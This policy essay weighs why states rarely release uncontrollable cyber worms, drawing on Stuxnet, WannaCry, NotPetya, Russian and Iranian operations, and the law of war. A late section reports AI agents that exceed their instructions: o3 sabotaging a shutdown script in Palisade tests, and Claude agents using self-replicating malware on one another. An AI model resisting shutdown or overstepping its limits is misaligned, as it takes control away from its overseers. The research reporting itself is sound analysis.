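A state that could tolerate sanctions might still fear starting a conflict it can't contain. Since 2011 the US has reserved the right to answer a cyberattack with any necessary means, including military force, and NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defense clause. Whether an operation counts as an armed attack depends on its consequences, such as deaths or destroyed property, rather than on the tools used.

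States that want to harm a rival without provoking a war usually try to keep the harm below the level that would justify a military response. They can't do that with a weapon whose effects they can't limit. They also can't choose which countries they provoke, since the worst damage may occur in one that had no part in the dispute.

Governments can misread even cyber operations with modest effects. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars of cyber conflict whom Nye cites, point out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger or an accident during spying. The victim's government would have to guess which, perhaps during a crisis.

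Little evidence suggests that fear of escalation has stopped anyone from releasing a worm. NotPetya damaged companies in several NATO countries but drew no military response. Russia's cyberattacks since 2022 have been much more destructive in Ukraine than in NATO countries, which is consistent with a fear of escalation, but Russia is at war with Ukraine, so the pattern would probably look similar without that fear.

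### Exploits worth more for spying

Halstead and Righetti list opportunity cost among the reasons against release. The skills and exploits that go into a destructive worm could be used instead for espionage, which governments tolerate in practice, unlike destruction. A spy who stays hidden can use the same exploit for years, whereas a conspicuous worm soon makes it worthless. As Nye notes, victims can make an exploit worthless by publishing the attacker's code, even if they don't know who attacked them.

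The exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya support this account. The US National Security Agency had kept the most important one for years and used it to gather intelligence. It became part of a worm only after the agency lost control of it. Halstead and Righetti also discuss FORCEDENTRY, which could take over an iPhone without any action by its user, as an exploit that might have powered a worm. The Israeli company NSO Group used it to deliver spyware to chosen individuals for its government clients. In both cases, the exploit's owners valued covert access more than destruction.

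### Speed, intensity and control

States may also avoid indiscriminate weapons because they are bad at achieving what states want. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations involve a trade-off between three qualities:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control covers both the system that the hackers have entered and the effects they produce through it.

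Improving a cyber operation's speed, scale or control tends to worsen the other two. An operation can do well on two of the three, but the third then suffers badly. Hackers who hurry have less time to study a network, so they make more mistakes and get caught more often. Hackers who attack more machines are more likely to be discovered and to hit unintended targets. Gaining more control takes extra preparation and usually means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets.

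He tested this on the five Russian operations against Ukraine described in the previous section. He judged control by whether victims discovered the operation early, whether it failed, how quickly they recovered and how much collateral damage it did. NotPetya was fast and intense but got out of control. BadRabbit was easier to control, but it took twice as long to develop and reached far fewer targets.

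Maschmeyer chose Ukraine partly because the trade-off should have been weakest there. Russian hackers knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology. But the study's sample is small, with five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group.

Others dispute how much the trade-off limits cyber operations. The cyber policy scholar Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several important factors in concluding that such operations have limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less attractive as a state's goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, agrees that US Cyber Command gives up speed for control and intensity, but attributes this to an organization built around patient intelligence work rather than to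 the technology itself. If that is right, better organization could ease the trade-off, and so could AI that studies target networks faster. Targeted attacks would then improve, and states would have less reason to consider indiscriminate ones.

The trade-off explains why states are tempted to release a worm as well as why they are reluctant. A state that gives up control can have both speed and intensity, which is roughly what Sandworm did in 2017 after its slower attacks on the power grid had produced disappointing results. But most states want something more specific than widespread damage. Halstead and Righetti note that states rarely aim for maximum destruction by any means, and that bombs and missiles are often more effective when they do want to destroy something. Commanders can photograph a bombed air defense site to see whether it still works, but after a cyberattack they may not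 know whether the site is disabled, or for how long.

### Law and norms

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, and attacks using weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A worm that disables every machine it reaches, civilian or military, seems to fit this description closely. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but most governments, including the US government, accept that inherently indiscriminate weapons are unlawful.

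The *Tallinn Manual* explains how an international group of lawyers thinks the laws of war apply to cyber operations. They wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, and the second edition appeared in 2017. It is not binding on governments. Under its interpretation, malware is unlawful if attackers cannot direct it at a military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A worm that spreads widely but harms only its military target could therefore be lawful.

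The ban has two large gaps. It applies only in armed conflict, and only to attacks, which the manual defines as operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of the experts did not regard data as an object. The experts also disagreed about how thoroughly malware must disable a machine for the machine to count as damaged. A worm that erased files but left computers working might fall outside the ban, even if the files were hospital records.

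In July 2015, a United Nations group of experts representing 20 governments, including Russia, China and the United States, endorsed eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under one of them, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The word "intentionally" weakens this norm, because a state could say that its worm reached a foreign hospital by accident.

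The UN norms protect certain targets rather than banning certain weapons. Nye thinks this is the more promising approach, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program. Inspectors also could not verify that a state had no cyberweapons, and a state that destroyed its cyberweapons could quickly write new ones. A state that breaks a norm can lose respect and influence, he argues, but only if others can tell who broke it.

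States have still broken these rules when doing so was useful to them. Sandworm cut power to part of Ukraine five months after a Russian representative endorsed the 2015 norms. Russia might argue that a conflict was already under way there, but it could not argue this about Poland, where attackers tried to disable a plant that heats homes in December 2025.

Nye's comparison with chemical weapons suggests that a ban works best when someone can enforce it. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons, but Japan used them in China, which could not retaliate in kind. Hitler did not use them against Britain or the United States, which Nye attributes to the threat of retaliation.

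The law may have more influence inside governments that take it seriously. Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon is lawful, and a military lawyer would find it hard to approve one that nobody can aim. This review mostly restrains states that were already unlikely to release an uncontrollable worm. Other states have usually behaved as the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires, but the ban does less to explain why.

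### State attacks since 2017

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the most obvious occasion for another attack like NotPetya. Security companies identified at least six wipers in Ukraine within a few months, and Russian hackers have continued to use wipers there. OffSeq's *New DynoWiper Malware Used in Attempted Sandworm Attack on Polish Power Sector* lists several that Sandworm has used against Ukraine's critical infrastructure since the invasion.

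Russia has used self-spreading malware since NotPetya, but with a much shorter reach. In March 2022 ESET described HermeticWizard, a worm that spread a wiper through local networks in Ukraine. The worm did not spread across the internet, and researchers found the wiper itself in only a few places outside Ukraine, including Latvia and Lithuania. Halstead and Righetti, citing a 2022 paper, say that Russia has not deployed a worm since NotPetya, which is slightly too strong.

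The attack on Viasat caused more spillover without using a worm. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers entered the management network of a satellite internet service used by Ukraine's military and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power. The damage spread beyond Ukraine because civilians in other countries used the same service. Russia accepted harm to foreign civilians, as it had with NotPetya, but the possible harm was limited because the attack could not spread beyond the service's customers.

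The December 2025 attack on Poland was more selective. It hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, during cold, snowy weather. CERT Polska compares it to arson because its only purpose was destruction. The hackers had begun exploring the heating plant's network months earlier. They distributed their wipers through the victims' own administrative systems, and the wiper used at the plant could not communicate with the hackers.

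The effects were small. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept producing electricity, and security software at the heating plant blocked the wiper. CERT Polska later found that the attack had also affected a second heating plant. The hackers were clearly willing to cause harm in a country Russia was not at war with, but they chose each target individually.

The war that began with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026 is an even harder test of state restraint. Iran was under bombardment and had already shown that it would use destructive malware. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Iranian cyberattacks would aim to harm ordinary citizens in order to put pressure on those citizens' leaders to end an unpopular war. A state with that aim has less reason than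 most to avoid an indiscriminate weapon.

Yet the best-known Iranian attack of the war hit a single company, Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. On March 11 hackers disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The malicious file they used could not spread inside or outside the company's network, according to SentinelOne. In April US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were also tampering with internet-exposed industrial controllers at water and energy facilities.

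By late March, people had claimed hundreds of cyberattacks connected to the war, but victims or officials had publicly confirmed only a handful, as Slowik (2026) reported for the security company Dataminr. US and Israeli hackers also chose specific targets, disrupting Iranian military communications, state media and government services, according to Briefly's *Iran Cyber Front*. In June, unidentified attackers interrupted services at several Iranian banks. SentinelOne's midyear assessment mentions no worm on either side.

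### Which reasons fit the record?

The proposed reasons for restraint did not apply equally to Russia and Iran. The ratings below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Reason for restraint | Russia from 2022 | Iran in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blowback | Moderate: widely shared software, but less trade with the West | Weak: the country was largely cut off from the internet |
| Identification and punishment | Weak: heavy sanctions already in place | Weak: already under air attack |
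| Escalation | Strong: a worm could spread to NATO countries | Moderate: a worm could draw in neutral countries |
| Saving exploits for spying | Strong: large, continuing intelligence needs | Moderate: many targets and few resources |
| Poor usefulness | Strong: missiles were available and more reliable | Disputed: wide civilian harm might serve its aims |

Fear of punishment does not explain Russia's or Iran's restraint well. Each state had already suffered most of what its opponents could threaten for a cyberattack, yet each still chose its targets rather than attacking indiscriminately. The other reasons are enough to explain Russia's restraint, but Iran's is harder to explain because none of the reasons applied strongly to it.

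A simpler explanation for Iran is that it had no suitable weapon. CSIS notes that air strikes and the internet shutdown had probably damaged Iran's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that its hackers mostly relied on known flaws. Preparing a sophisticated destructive cyberattack can take months, and Iran had much faster ways to strike back.

A lack of suitable weapons is a less convincing explanation for the strongest states' restraint. Halstead and Righetti think that states in their top class, which can field teams of about 1,000 hackers, could probably have carried out a broadly destructive worm attack at any time from 1998 to 2023, yet they know of none that released a worm to cause broad global destruction. NotPetya is the nearest case, and they believe Russia meant to confine its damage to Ukraine. Those states must have lacked a reason to release such a worm, or had better uses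 for their exploits.

In April 2017, a leak of the National Security Agency's exploits gave every state powerful exploits that were free and that there was no point in saving, because a patch already existed. Within about two months, North Korea and Russia had both released worms that used them. This suggests that a shortage of spare exploits had been holding some states back. But dozens of other governments could have downloaded the same files, and there is no sign that any of them released a comparable worm.

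Past restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how some states will act than of how others will. AI that finds exploits cheaply, or a worm that relies on common weaknesses as the Toronto prototype did, would end the shortage of exploits and make saving them less important. That would not give the United States or China a reason to want worldwide damage, but it could matter a great deal for a state like Iran, which in 2026 had a motive for causing widespread harm and probably lacked the means.

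## Can built-in limits keep a self-spreading weapon under control?

A state that fears blowback might still release a worm if it believed built-in limits would keep the worm off its own networks, whether or not those limits worked. In the first section's invented example, an attacker who put the chance of blowback at 50 percent preferred a targeted attack. With the other numbers unchanged, the attacker would prefer to release the worm if that estimate fell below about 33 percent.

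Built-in limits can confine a worm's damage to its target if the target is unusual enough for the worm to recognize, but they have been much less effective at controlling where the worm spreads.

### Four kinds of limit

Before doing any damage, a worm can check a machine for particular equipment or for signs of its country, such as language settings. Checks for rare equipment seldom produce a false match, but checks for country are less accurate because embassies and foreign branch offices often keep their home country's settings. NotPetya relied on an even weaker limit, entering through Ukrainian accounting software, and it reached companies around the world.

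Attackers can also cap copying, but the effect depends on whether they limit the number of machines each copy infects or the number of generations. If each copy is limited to three new machines and always reaches that limit, the tenth generation alone will contain 59,049 infections. If copying also stops after the third generation, the total will be only 39 (3 + 9 + 27). But a worm that stops so early may never reach its target, so a tight cap removes much of the reason for using a worm.

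A weapon with an expiry date is programmed so that every copy stops spreading or deletes itself on a certain day. This requires no contact with the author, but it doesn't prevent damage before that day, and a fast worm like WannaCry can spread widely within days.

An off switch could stop the weapon sooner. Each copy has to check for a signal, so the switch fails on machines that a firewall or an unplugged cable has cut off. Defenders may also find the switch. A researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked. An attacker who wants a worm to survive therefore has a reason to leave the switch out.

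### Stuxnet, the careful case

Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to combine these limits. The worm sabotaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

Langner (2013), an industrial security specialist, showed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Stuxnet contained two different attacks. The earlier one exploited Iran's method of coping with unreliable centrifuges. When a centrifuge began to fail, valves cut it off from the others, and a second set of valves released any excess gas pressure that resulted. Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran these valves so that pressure would build up and strain the rotors. The later attack changed the rotors' speed and was about a tenth as complex.

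Stuxnet's developers limited it in several ways. The worm checked for Siemens industrial software and for controllers arranged like those at Natanz, and its destructive code stayed inactive everywhere else. Copies on USB drives deleted themselves after infecting three computers. An early version stopped spreading on July 4, 2009, less than two weeks after the developers prepared a replacement, and later versions had an expiry date of June 24, 2012. The worm could also receive commands from control servers and had a routine to uninstall itself.

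Building Stuxnet took a lot of work. Researchers at the security company Symantec guessed in their 2011 *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that five to ten core developers, supported by many others, had spent about six months on it. They thought the developers would have needed a replica of the plant's control equipment for testing.

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz anyway. The attackers planted it at five organizations with a presence in Iran, in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. The computers that program industrial controllers are rarely online, so the worm had to reach them through local networks and USB drives. Those routes also led to the organizations' business partners. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines in more than 155 countries, with about 60 percent of the machines in Iran. The count included only machines that could contact the control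 servers, so the true number was probably higher.

The attackers probably could not have predicted how far each version would spread. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to the original five organizations and found that the March 2010 version accounted for 69 percent of those infections. The attackers planted the almost identical April version at the same organization and two others, but it spread much less. The April version may have started in a department with stricter security, or the recovered samples may be unrepresentative. If the difference is real, where a worm starts can matter more than its code.

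Despite all these infections, investigators know of no physical damage outside Natanz, so the check on the target's configuration apparently worked. Even the damage at Natanz is uncertain. Langner notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that other faults could explain the centrifuge problems inspectors reported in 2009. Stuxnet supports the argument in War on the Rocks that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated.

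The attackers did lose their secrecy. A security company in Belarus reported Stuxnet on June 17, 2010. By mid-September, Microsoft had patched two of the four previously unknown flaws the worm used, the issuer of two stolen digital certificates had revoked them, and researchers had found the code that altered industrial controllers. Each copy of the worm also carried a record of the computers it had passed through, presumably for the attackers' benefit, and Symantec used this record to trace the infections back to the first victims.

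The New York Times reported that the worm's wide spread led to its discovery, but others dispute this. The attackers may also have stopped caring whether it was found. Langner notes that they became less secretive between the first attack and the second, and speculates that they had become more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in staying hidden. Symantec thought they might have accepted the extra infections in order to reach the target, and had probably finished their initial attack before anyone found the worm.

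The attackers also could not easily have recalled Stuxnet. On August 22, 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the control servers. The block would also have prevented infected machines there from receiving an order to uninstall.

Stuxnet is a poor model for a weapon meant to cause widespread damage. Its developers could distinguish the target from other sites because few places had the same equipment in the same arrangement. Someone who wants to wipe computers across a whole country has no such distinguishing feature to use, since the computers in the next country run the same software. Stuxnet also shows that careful design doesn't protect an attacker from exposure, though that matters less to an attacker who expects a worldwide attack to attract attention anyway.

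### Rules for disciplined offense

Several proposals try to turn this kind of care into rules. Cybersecurity scholars Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argue that cyberweapons are not inherently indiscriminate. For the use of one to be acceptable, they say, the attacker must be able to direct it at designated targets, and it must do little significant harm to anyone else.

To meet the first condition, operators need detailed knowledge of the target, ideally down to serial numbers, so that the weapon can check whether a system matches. To meet the second, they need to know who else relies on the target. If a health ministry uses the foreign ministry's mail server, an attack on the server cuts off both ministries, even if the weapon identified it correctly. The US National Academies concluded that a cyberattack's indirect effects usually matter more than its direct ones, while the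 reverse is usually true of a physical attack. Cyber conflict scholars Perkovich and Levite (2017) add that operators may struggle to predict a cyberweapon's effects with any confidence.

Bellovin and his colleagues also ask attackers to consider what others will do with the weapon. Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself, a worm leaves copies that anyone who finds them can study and reuse, with the limits removed. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's remark that Stuxnet provided a useful blueprint for future attackers. Bellovin and his colleagues suggest making the code hard to analyze, or revealing the flaws it used once the operation is over so that potential victims can patch them. But an intelligence agency that revealed the flaws would lose exploits it might want for spying.

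The security specialist Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected that a draft of this work put spying tools and destructive tools in one category, and that this confused its proposals on keeping weapons from spreading. Five years later he helped write a more practical set of rules. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, ask operators to do the following:

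- Test tools thoroughly on simulated networks before using them.
- Choose targets individually, and avoid dangerous devices such as medical equipment even as stepping stones to the real target.
- Give any worm clear boundaries, a check on its surroundings and an off switch that works at all times.
- Secure any hidden access so that criminals can't use it.
- Keep logs of what operators do, and get political approval for operations.

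They compare two spying campaigns to show the difference. Russian hackers hid a backdoor in software from the American company SolarWinds. It reached thousands of organizations, but the hackers disabled it in almost all of them and pursued a small number of targets. Chinese hackers broke into every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange mail server they could find and left backdoors with easily guessed passwords, which exposed tens of thousands of networks to ransomware gangs.

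Adams and colleagues consider the SolarWinds operation somewhat responsible, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* groups it with WannaCry and NotPetya as something responsible states don't do. Governments have no commonly accepted framework for deciding such cases, according to analysts at DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, so a state can call almost any operation responsible.

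Britain officially emphasizes procedure. The UK National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits the country's offensive hackers to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. They must study the target's systems beforehand, use tools whose behavior they can predict and control, and get approval at several stages. Ministers approve the force's activities, and judges and a parliamentary committee oversee them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Britain contrasts this approach with "reckless" operations such as NotPetya and the Exchange hack. The force generally doesn't acknowledge its operations, so outsiders can't check how well it follows its principles. It also concedes that the effects of its operations are often very hard to measure.

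A serving National Cyber Force official, writing in a personal capacity as "DW", already wants looser rules. In a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), DW proposes replacing "precise" with "proportionate" and letting autonomous tools switch quickly from planned targets to new ones, within limits set in advance. DW argues that if a precise attack misses, the operators have to start again, and defenders may block the method within hours. DW insists that the change would not make operations indiscriminate. In the same collection, Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, answers that democracies must commit to responsible behavior to earn public permission for such operations at all.

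Under DW's proposal, someone would still have to set the boundaries and take responsibility for them, so it would not permit an uncontrollable worm. But during the attack, software would select targets instead of a person, so whether the boundaries hold would depend on the software's decisions.

### Would AI make a worm more discriminating?

Adams and colleagues wrote that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm." They meant software that senses where it is and acts accordingly. An AI model could do this far better than a fixed check. It could read the documents on a machine and work out that it was in a hospital, whatever the language settings. It might find a network diagram and learn that a clinic depended on the server it was about to disable. Stuxnet's developers had to collect such knowledge in advance, but an AI worm could collect much of it on arrival.

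If this worked, it would reduce expected blowback and the risk of angering countries outside the dispute. A state that now rejects worms as too crude might reconsider. But the same judgment would also improve targeted attacks, which would partly offset the added appeal of release. In the earlier example, if the best targeted attack were worth 5 instead of 4, release would be the better choice only if the chance of blowback were below 20 percent, instead of 33 percent.

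A worm that an attacker could aim, steer and stop would no longer count as uncontrollable. The larger danger is an attacker who wrongly trusts a worm's built-in limits, and there are several reasons to expect such limits to fail.

The worm may misidentify whose machine it is on. Many organizations rent space on shared servers, where a military contractor and a children's charity may be on the same physical machine. The files on that machine may not show who else depends on it. Defenders who learned that the worm spared hospitals or a particular country could also make their own machines look like they belonged to a hospital or were in that country. The attacker would then have to choose between a worm that is easy to fool and one that ignores signs of protected status, including genuine ones.

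If some copies ignore the limits and pass this fault on, they will also tend to spread faster than the rest, because they can infect more machines. Copying an instruction exactly is easy, but a model may interpret it differently on different machines or lose track of it during a long task. Suppose one copy in a thousand has the fault. If each faulty copy infects three machines and every other copy infects two, the two groups will be about the same size after 17 generations. These numbers are invented, and the University of Toronto prototype came nowhere near 17 generations in its week-long runs. An exact copy of a sound program might never develop the fault.

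Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a rogue military robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a hacking agent can keep copying itself. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military hacking agent. They expect competition to push states into fielding such agents before testing them fully, so the first ones may have weaker limits than their builders would like.

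### When the task conflicts with the limit

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In tests Palisade Research described in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The Claude agents in the first section also exceeded their instructions when they used self-replicating malware on one another.

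Critics of the shutdown tests argued that the model was probably trying to finish its task rather than to survive. That affects how worrying the result is for AI safety in general, but it should hardly reassure someone trying to recall a worm. A worm with limits has conflicting instructions to spread and to leave certain networks alone. An agent that gives too much weight to finishing its task would spread into the networks it was told to avoid.

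Models also fail by refusing the task, as the largest Qwen model often did in Palisade's replication experiments. Refusals don't harm bystanders, but they are further evidence that an attacker can't be sure what a model will do.

These results come from a few staged situations and from models that companies built for general use. They show that an agent can ignore a limit, but give little evidence of how often it would. An attacker could train a model to be more obedient, or keep the most important decision away from it by having ordinary fixed code check the machine and release the destructive part only if the check succeeded, as Stuxnet's did. This would work for limits that simple code can test, such as the presence of a certain controller, but not for the judgments that make AI attractive for this purpose, such as recognizing a hospital from its files. It also would not restrain a model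 that can alter the code around it or that does damage while breaking in.

Testing before release can't establish whether a worm's built-in limits will work. If the worm misclassifies one network in a thousand and reaches 10,000 networks, it will make about ten mistakes, with roughly a one in 22,000 chance of making none. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the networks the worm will reach, most of which belong to strangers and change every week.

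Few attackers would go to that trouble. Even with an error rate of nearly 6 percent, a weapon could get through 50 rehearsals without a mistake, which might well convince the attacker that the limits work. Across 10,000 networks, that rate could mean almost 600 unintended victims, some possibly in the attacker's own country.

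## When might a state release one anyway?

A state is most likely to release an uncontrollable worm if it has few connected computers of its own, is already under heavy sanctions, is at war or close to collapse, can shift the blame to someone else, or wrongly believes it can control the weapon. North Korea met the first two conditions when its WannaCry worm appeared in May 2017. WannaCry is the clearest case of a government's malware spreading across the open internet with no limit on whom it hit.

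### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017. It entered Windows computers through a National Security Agency exploit that had leaked four weeks earlier, locked their files and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin. Each infected machine then tried to infect other computers on its own network and at random internet addresses, so nobody chose the victims. They included Britain's National Health Service, FedEx, Renault and Russia's interior ministry, according to *WannaCry (2017)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated center CCDCOE.

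About seven hours into the attack, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins paid about $10 to register a web address that each copy of the worm checked, and found that this stopped most copies from locking files. By then, the worm had reached about 230,000 computers. Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, claimed that registering the address prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. If North Korea meant the address as an off switch, it had neglected to register it, so a stranger could use it first.

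Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's damage at roughly $1 billion, with a credible range of $1 billion to $4 billion. They got the lower figure by scaling up a £6 million estimate of the cost to English hospitals, and they have little confidence in it. A British government estimate put the health service's losses at £92 million, so the lower figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. The upper figure assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, which is probably too high because WannaCry did less harm to each machine.

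North Korea earned almost nothing from this. More than a week after the attack, 302 victims had paid $116,000, according to estimates in SecurityWeek. The total eventually reached about $250,000, or roughly one dollar per infected computer, and it is unclear whether North Korea ever cashed any of it. WannaCry used the same three bitcoin addresses for everyone, whereas ransomware normally creates a separate address for each victim so that its operators can tell who has paid. Victims who paid had to wait hours or days for a reply, and eventually the attackers stopped answering.

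### Did it escape early?

These mistakes were so basic that several specialists suspected an accident. Jake Williams, a malware expert quoted in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, called them "mind-blowing". Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint said in The Daily Beast's *New Clue in Ransomware Attack Points to Kim Jong Un* that his instinct was that the release was accidental or premature, unless the attackers were simply unsophisticated. In 2025, Hutchins said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that the code looked like unfinished work that had leaked. Researchers had found an earlier version in February 2017 that could not spread by itself. The attackers apparently added that ability in the weeks after the exploit leaked, and a test could easily have gone wrong at that stage.

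But North Korea had a reason to hurry, because the leaked exploit was losing value as people installed Microsoft's patch. A rushed release would look much like an accidental one. The Daily Beast pointed out that North Korea's hackers typically combined grand ambition with missed details.

Some analysts at first doubted that a government was involved. An expert at the security company Bitdefender told SecurityWeek that a state would be unlikely to use such a powerful exploit for anything but spying. That argument is weak because the exploit was already public. Fortune (2017) reported that Symantec tied the worm to Lazarus, a hacking group widely believed to work for North Korea, but saw signs that the hackers were not pursuing the government's goals. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand later blamed the North Korean government. Their statements are good evidence of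 who built the worm but don't establish whether anyone in Pyongyang approved its release.

If the release was an accident, WannaCry is weaker evidence that North Korea would knowingly accept the consequences of such an attack, and mainly evidence that a state can accidentally release a worm it is still building. Either way, somebody working for North Korea wrote ransomware that attacked random addresses around the world, which is hard to explain unless they planned to release something like it.

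### What the record teaches Pyongyang

North Korea turned to cybercrime because international sanctions had cut off most of its legal ways of earning foreign currency. Its targeted thefts have been far more successful than WannaCry.

| Operation | Year | Amount taken | Compared with WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry ransoms | 2017 | About $250,000 | 1 |
| Theft from Bangladesh's central bank | 2016 | $81 million | About 320 times as much |
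| Theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange | 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion | About 6,000 times as much |

North Korea may not be able to spend everything it took from Bybit, but even a small fraction would be far more than WannaCry collected in ransoms. WannaCry's payment system was faulty, but even if the owners of all 230,000 infected computers had paid $300 each, the total would have been $69 million, less than the hackers took from one bank in Bangladesh. Without the off switch, the worm might have infected 20 million machines. If one owner in a hundred had then paid, it would still have earned only $60 million, while doing far more damage.

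North Korea has not released a comparable worm since. Halstead and Righetti think its success with targeted attacks may make it less likely to try again, though it may also lack the skill to find such powerful exploits itself. They also note that North Korea founded its main cyberattack unit in 1998, when lone hackers were regularly releasing worms that spread around the world. The unit could presumably have done the same over the following decade, but no major worm from those years has been traced to it.

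North Korea probably learned less from the punishment for WannaCry than from how little the worm earned. In September 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer in a single case over WannaCry, the Bangladesh theft and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. North Korea therefore received about the same punishment for a worm that disrupted hospitals as for robbing a bank. It could reasonably conclude that worms are unprofitable, but not that releasing them is especially risky. That would discourage it from releasing another worm to make money, but not to cause destruction.

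### The harm to China

WannaCry also hit China, the country North Korea depends on most. By May 14, half of the infected internet addresses were in China, according to the country's national response center, as quoted in Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017). The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 counted 29,372 infected institutions, including government offices and hospitals (*Ransomware hits 'hundreds of thousands' of China PCs*, 2017). Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017) gave nearly the same number, but for internet addresses, so the true number of institutions may be lower. About 20,000 PetroChina petrol stations lost their internet access and could not take card or phone payments, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *30,000 Chinese organizations and government depts. hit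 by 'WannaCry'* (He and Zhao, 2017).

China could have punished North Korea severely by cutting trade or aid. But its government said little about the attack at the time, according to The Jakarta Post (2017), and there is no public sign that it retaliated later. China supported tighter United Nations sanctions that year, but those were a response to missile and nuclear tests. North Korea was evidently willing to embarrass China, its protector, since it carried out one of those missile tests two days after WannaCry appeared, on the morning President Xi Jinping opened a major summit in Beijing.

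North Korea may have learned that China will tolerate a lot of damage, perhaps because China fears a North Korean collapse more than it resents the damage. But it would be risky to assume that China would tolerate a worse attack. In a simple model by Halstead and Righetti, four more hours of unchecked spread would have taken WannaCry from 230,000 infections to about two million. If half of those had been in China, a million Chinese computers would have lost their files. A worm that closed Chinese ports or banks for weeks would also stop the trade that keeps North Korea supplied, even if China punished no one.

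### Little left to lose

A country with few connected computers would suffer less direct blowback (a lower H), and a country already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from new ones (a lower R). In the first section's invented example, release was worth 2.6 and the best targeted attack was worth 4. If H falls from 8 to 1 and R from 3 to 0.5, the value of release rises to 8.1.

North Korea fits this description, but it also has unusually good alternatives, so its T is high. An equally isolated state that could not rob banks or exchanges would be more likely to choose a worm.

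Both kinds of protection have limits. Sanctions rarely leave a state with nothing more to lose, and even an isolated government has trading partners. Isolation from the internet can also be temporary, as it was during Iran's shutdown in 2026. A worm released during a shutdown might do little harm at home at first, but copies could still be spreading abroad when the country reconnected.

### War and survival

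A state at war may want to disrupt its enemy's economy, whereas few governments want chaos for its own sake in peacetime. A worm is badly suited to disabling a particular radar station on a particular night, but it can work well when the attacker needs to hit some of a very large number of targets and doesn't much care which. Sanctions and diplomatic protests also matter less to a country that is already being bombed.

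War alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a state release an uncontrollable cyberweapon, since neither Russia after 2022 nor Iran in 2026 released a worm like NotPetya. A country at war usually has missiles, drones and saboteurs, which are all easier to aim. A state would probably be most tempted if it were losing and running out of other ways to strike back.

The leaders of a collapsing regime may also stop caring about what happens to their own country. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and utilities as the Allied armies advanced. Many officials and commanders, including his armaments minister, Albert Speer, obstructed the order, in part because Germans would need those things after the war. Carrying it out required thousands of people to cooperate, and many of them could delay or refuse. A handful of people could release a worm, so a leader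 in that position would have fewer subordinates to persuade.

### Proxies and false confidence

A government that fears punishment may hand a weapon to criminals, contractors or supposedly independent activists. This lowers the chance of punishment (a), but Dubber and Lazar warn that such proxies may lack the discipline and technical oversight needed to prevent accidental spread. They urge governments never to give proxies autonomous hacking agents.

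Proxies may also have aims of their own. APT41, a group of Chinese state-linked contractors, has attacked video game companies for personal profit. If the hackers behind WannaCry were acting for themselves, as Symantec's observations suggested, something similar happened in North Korea. In such cases the government doesn't decide whether to release the weapon, so it has no chance to weigh the blowback.

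A government that uses proxies also has a reason to keep its most valuable tools, such as rare exploits, from them. It would have less reason to withhold a worm built on common weaknesses and a free AI model.

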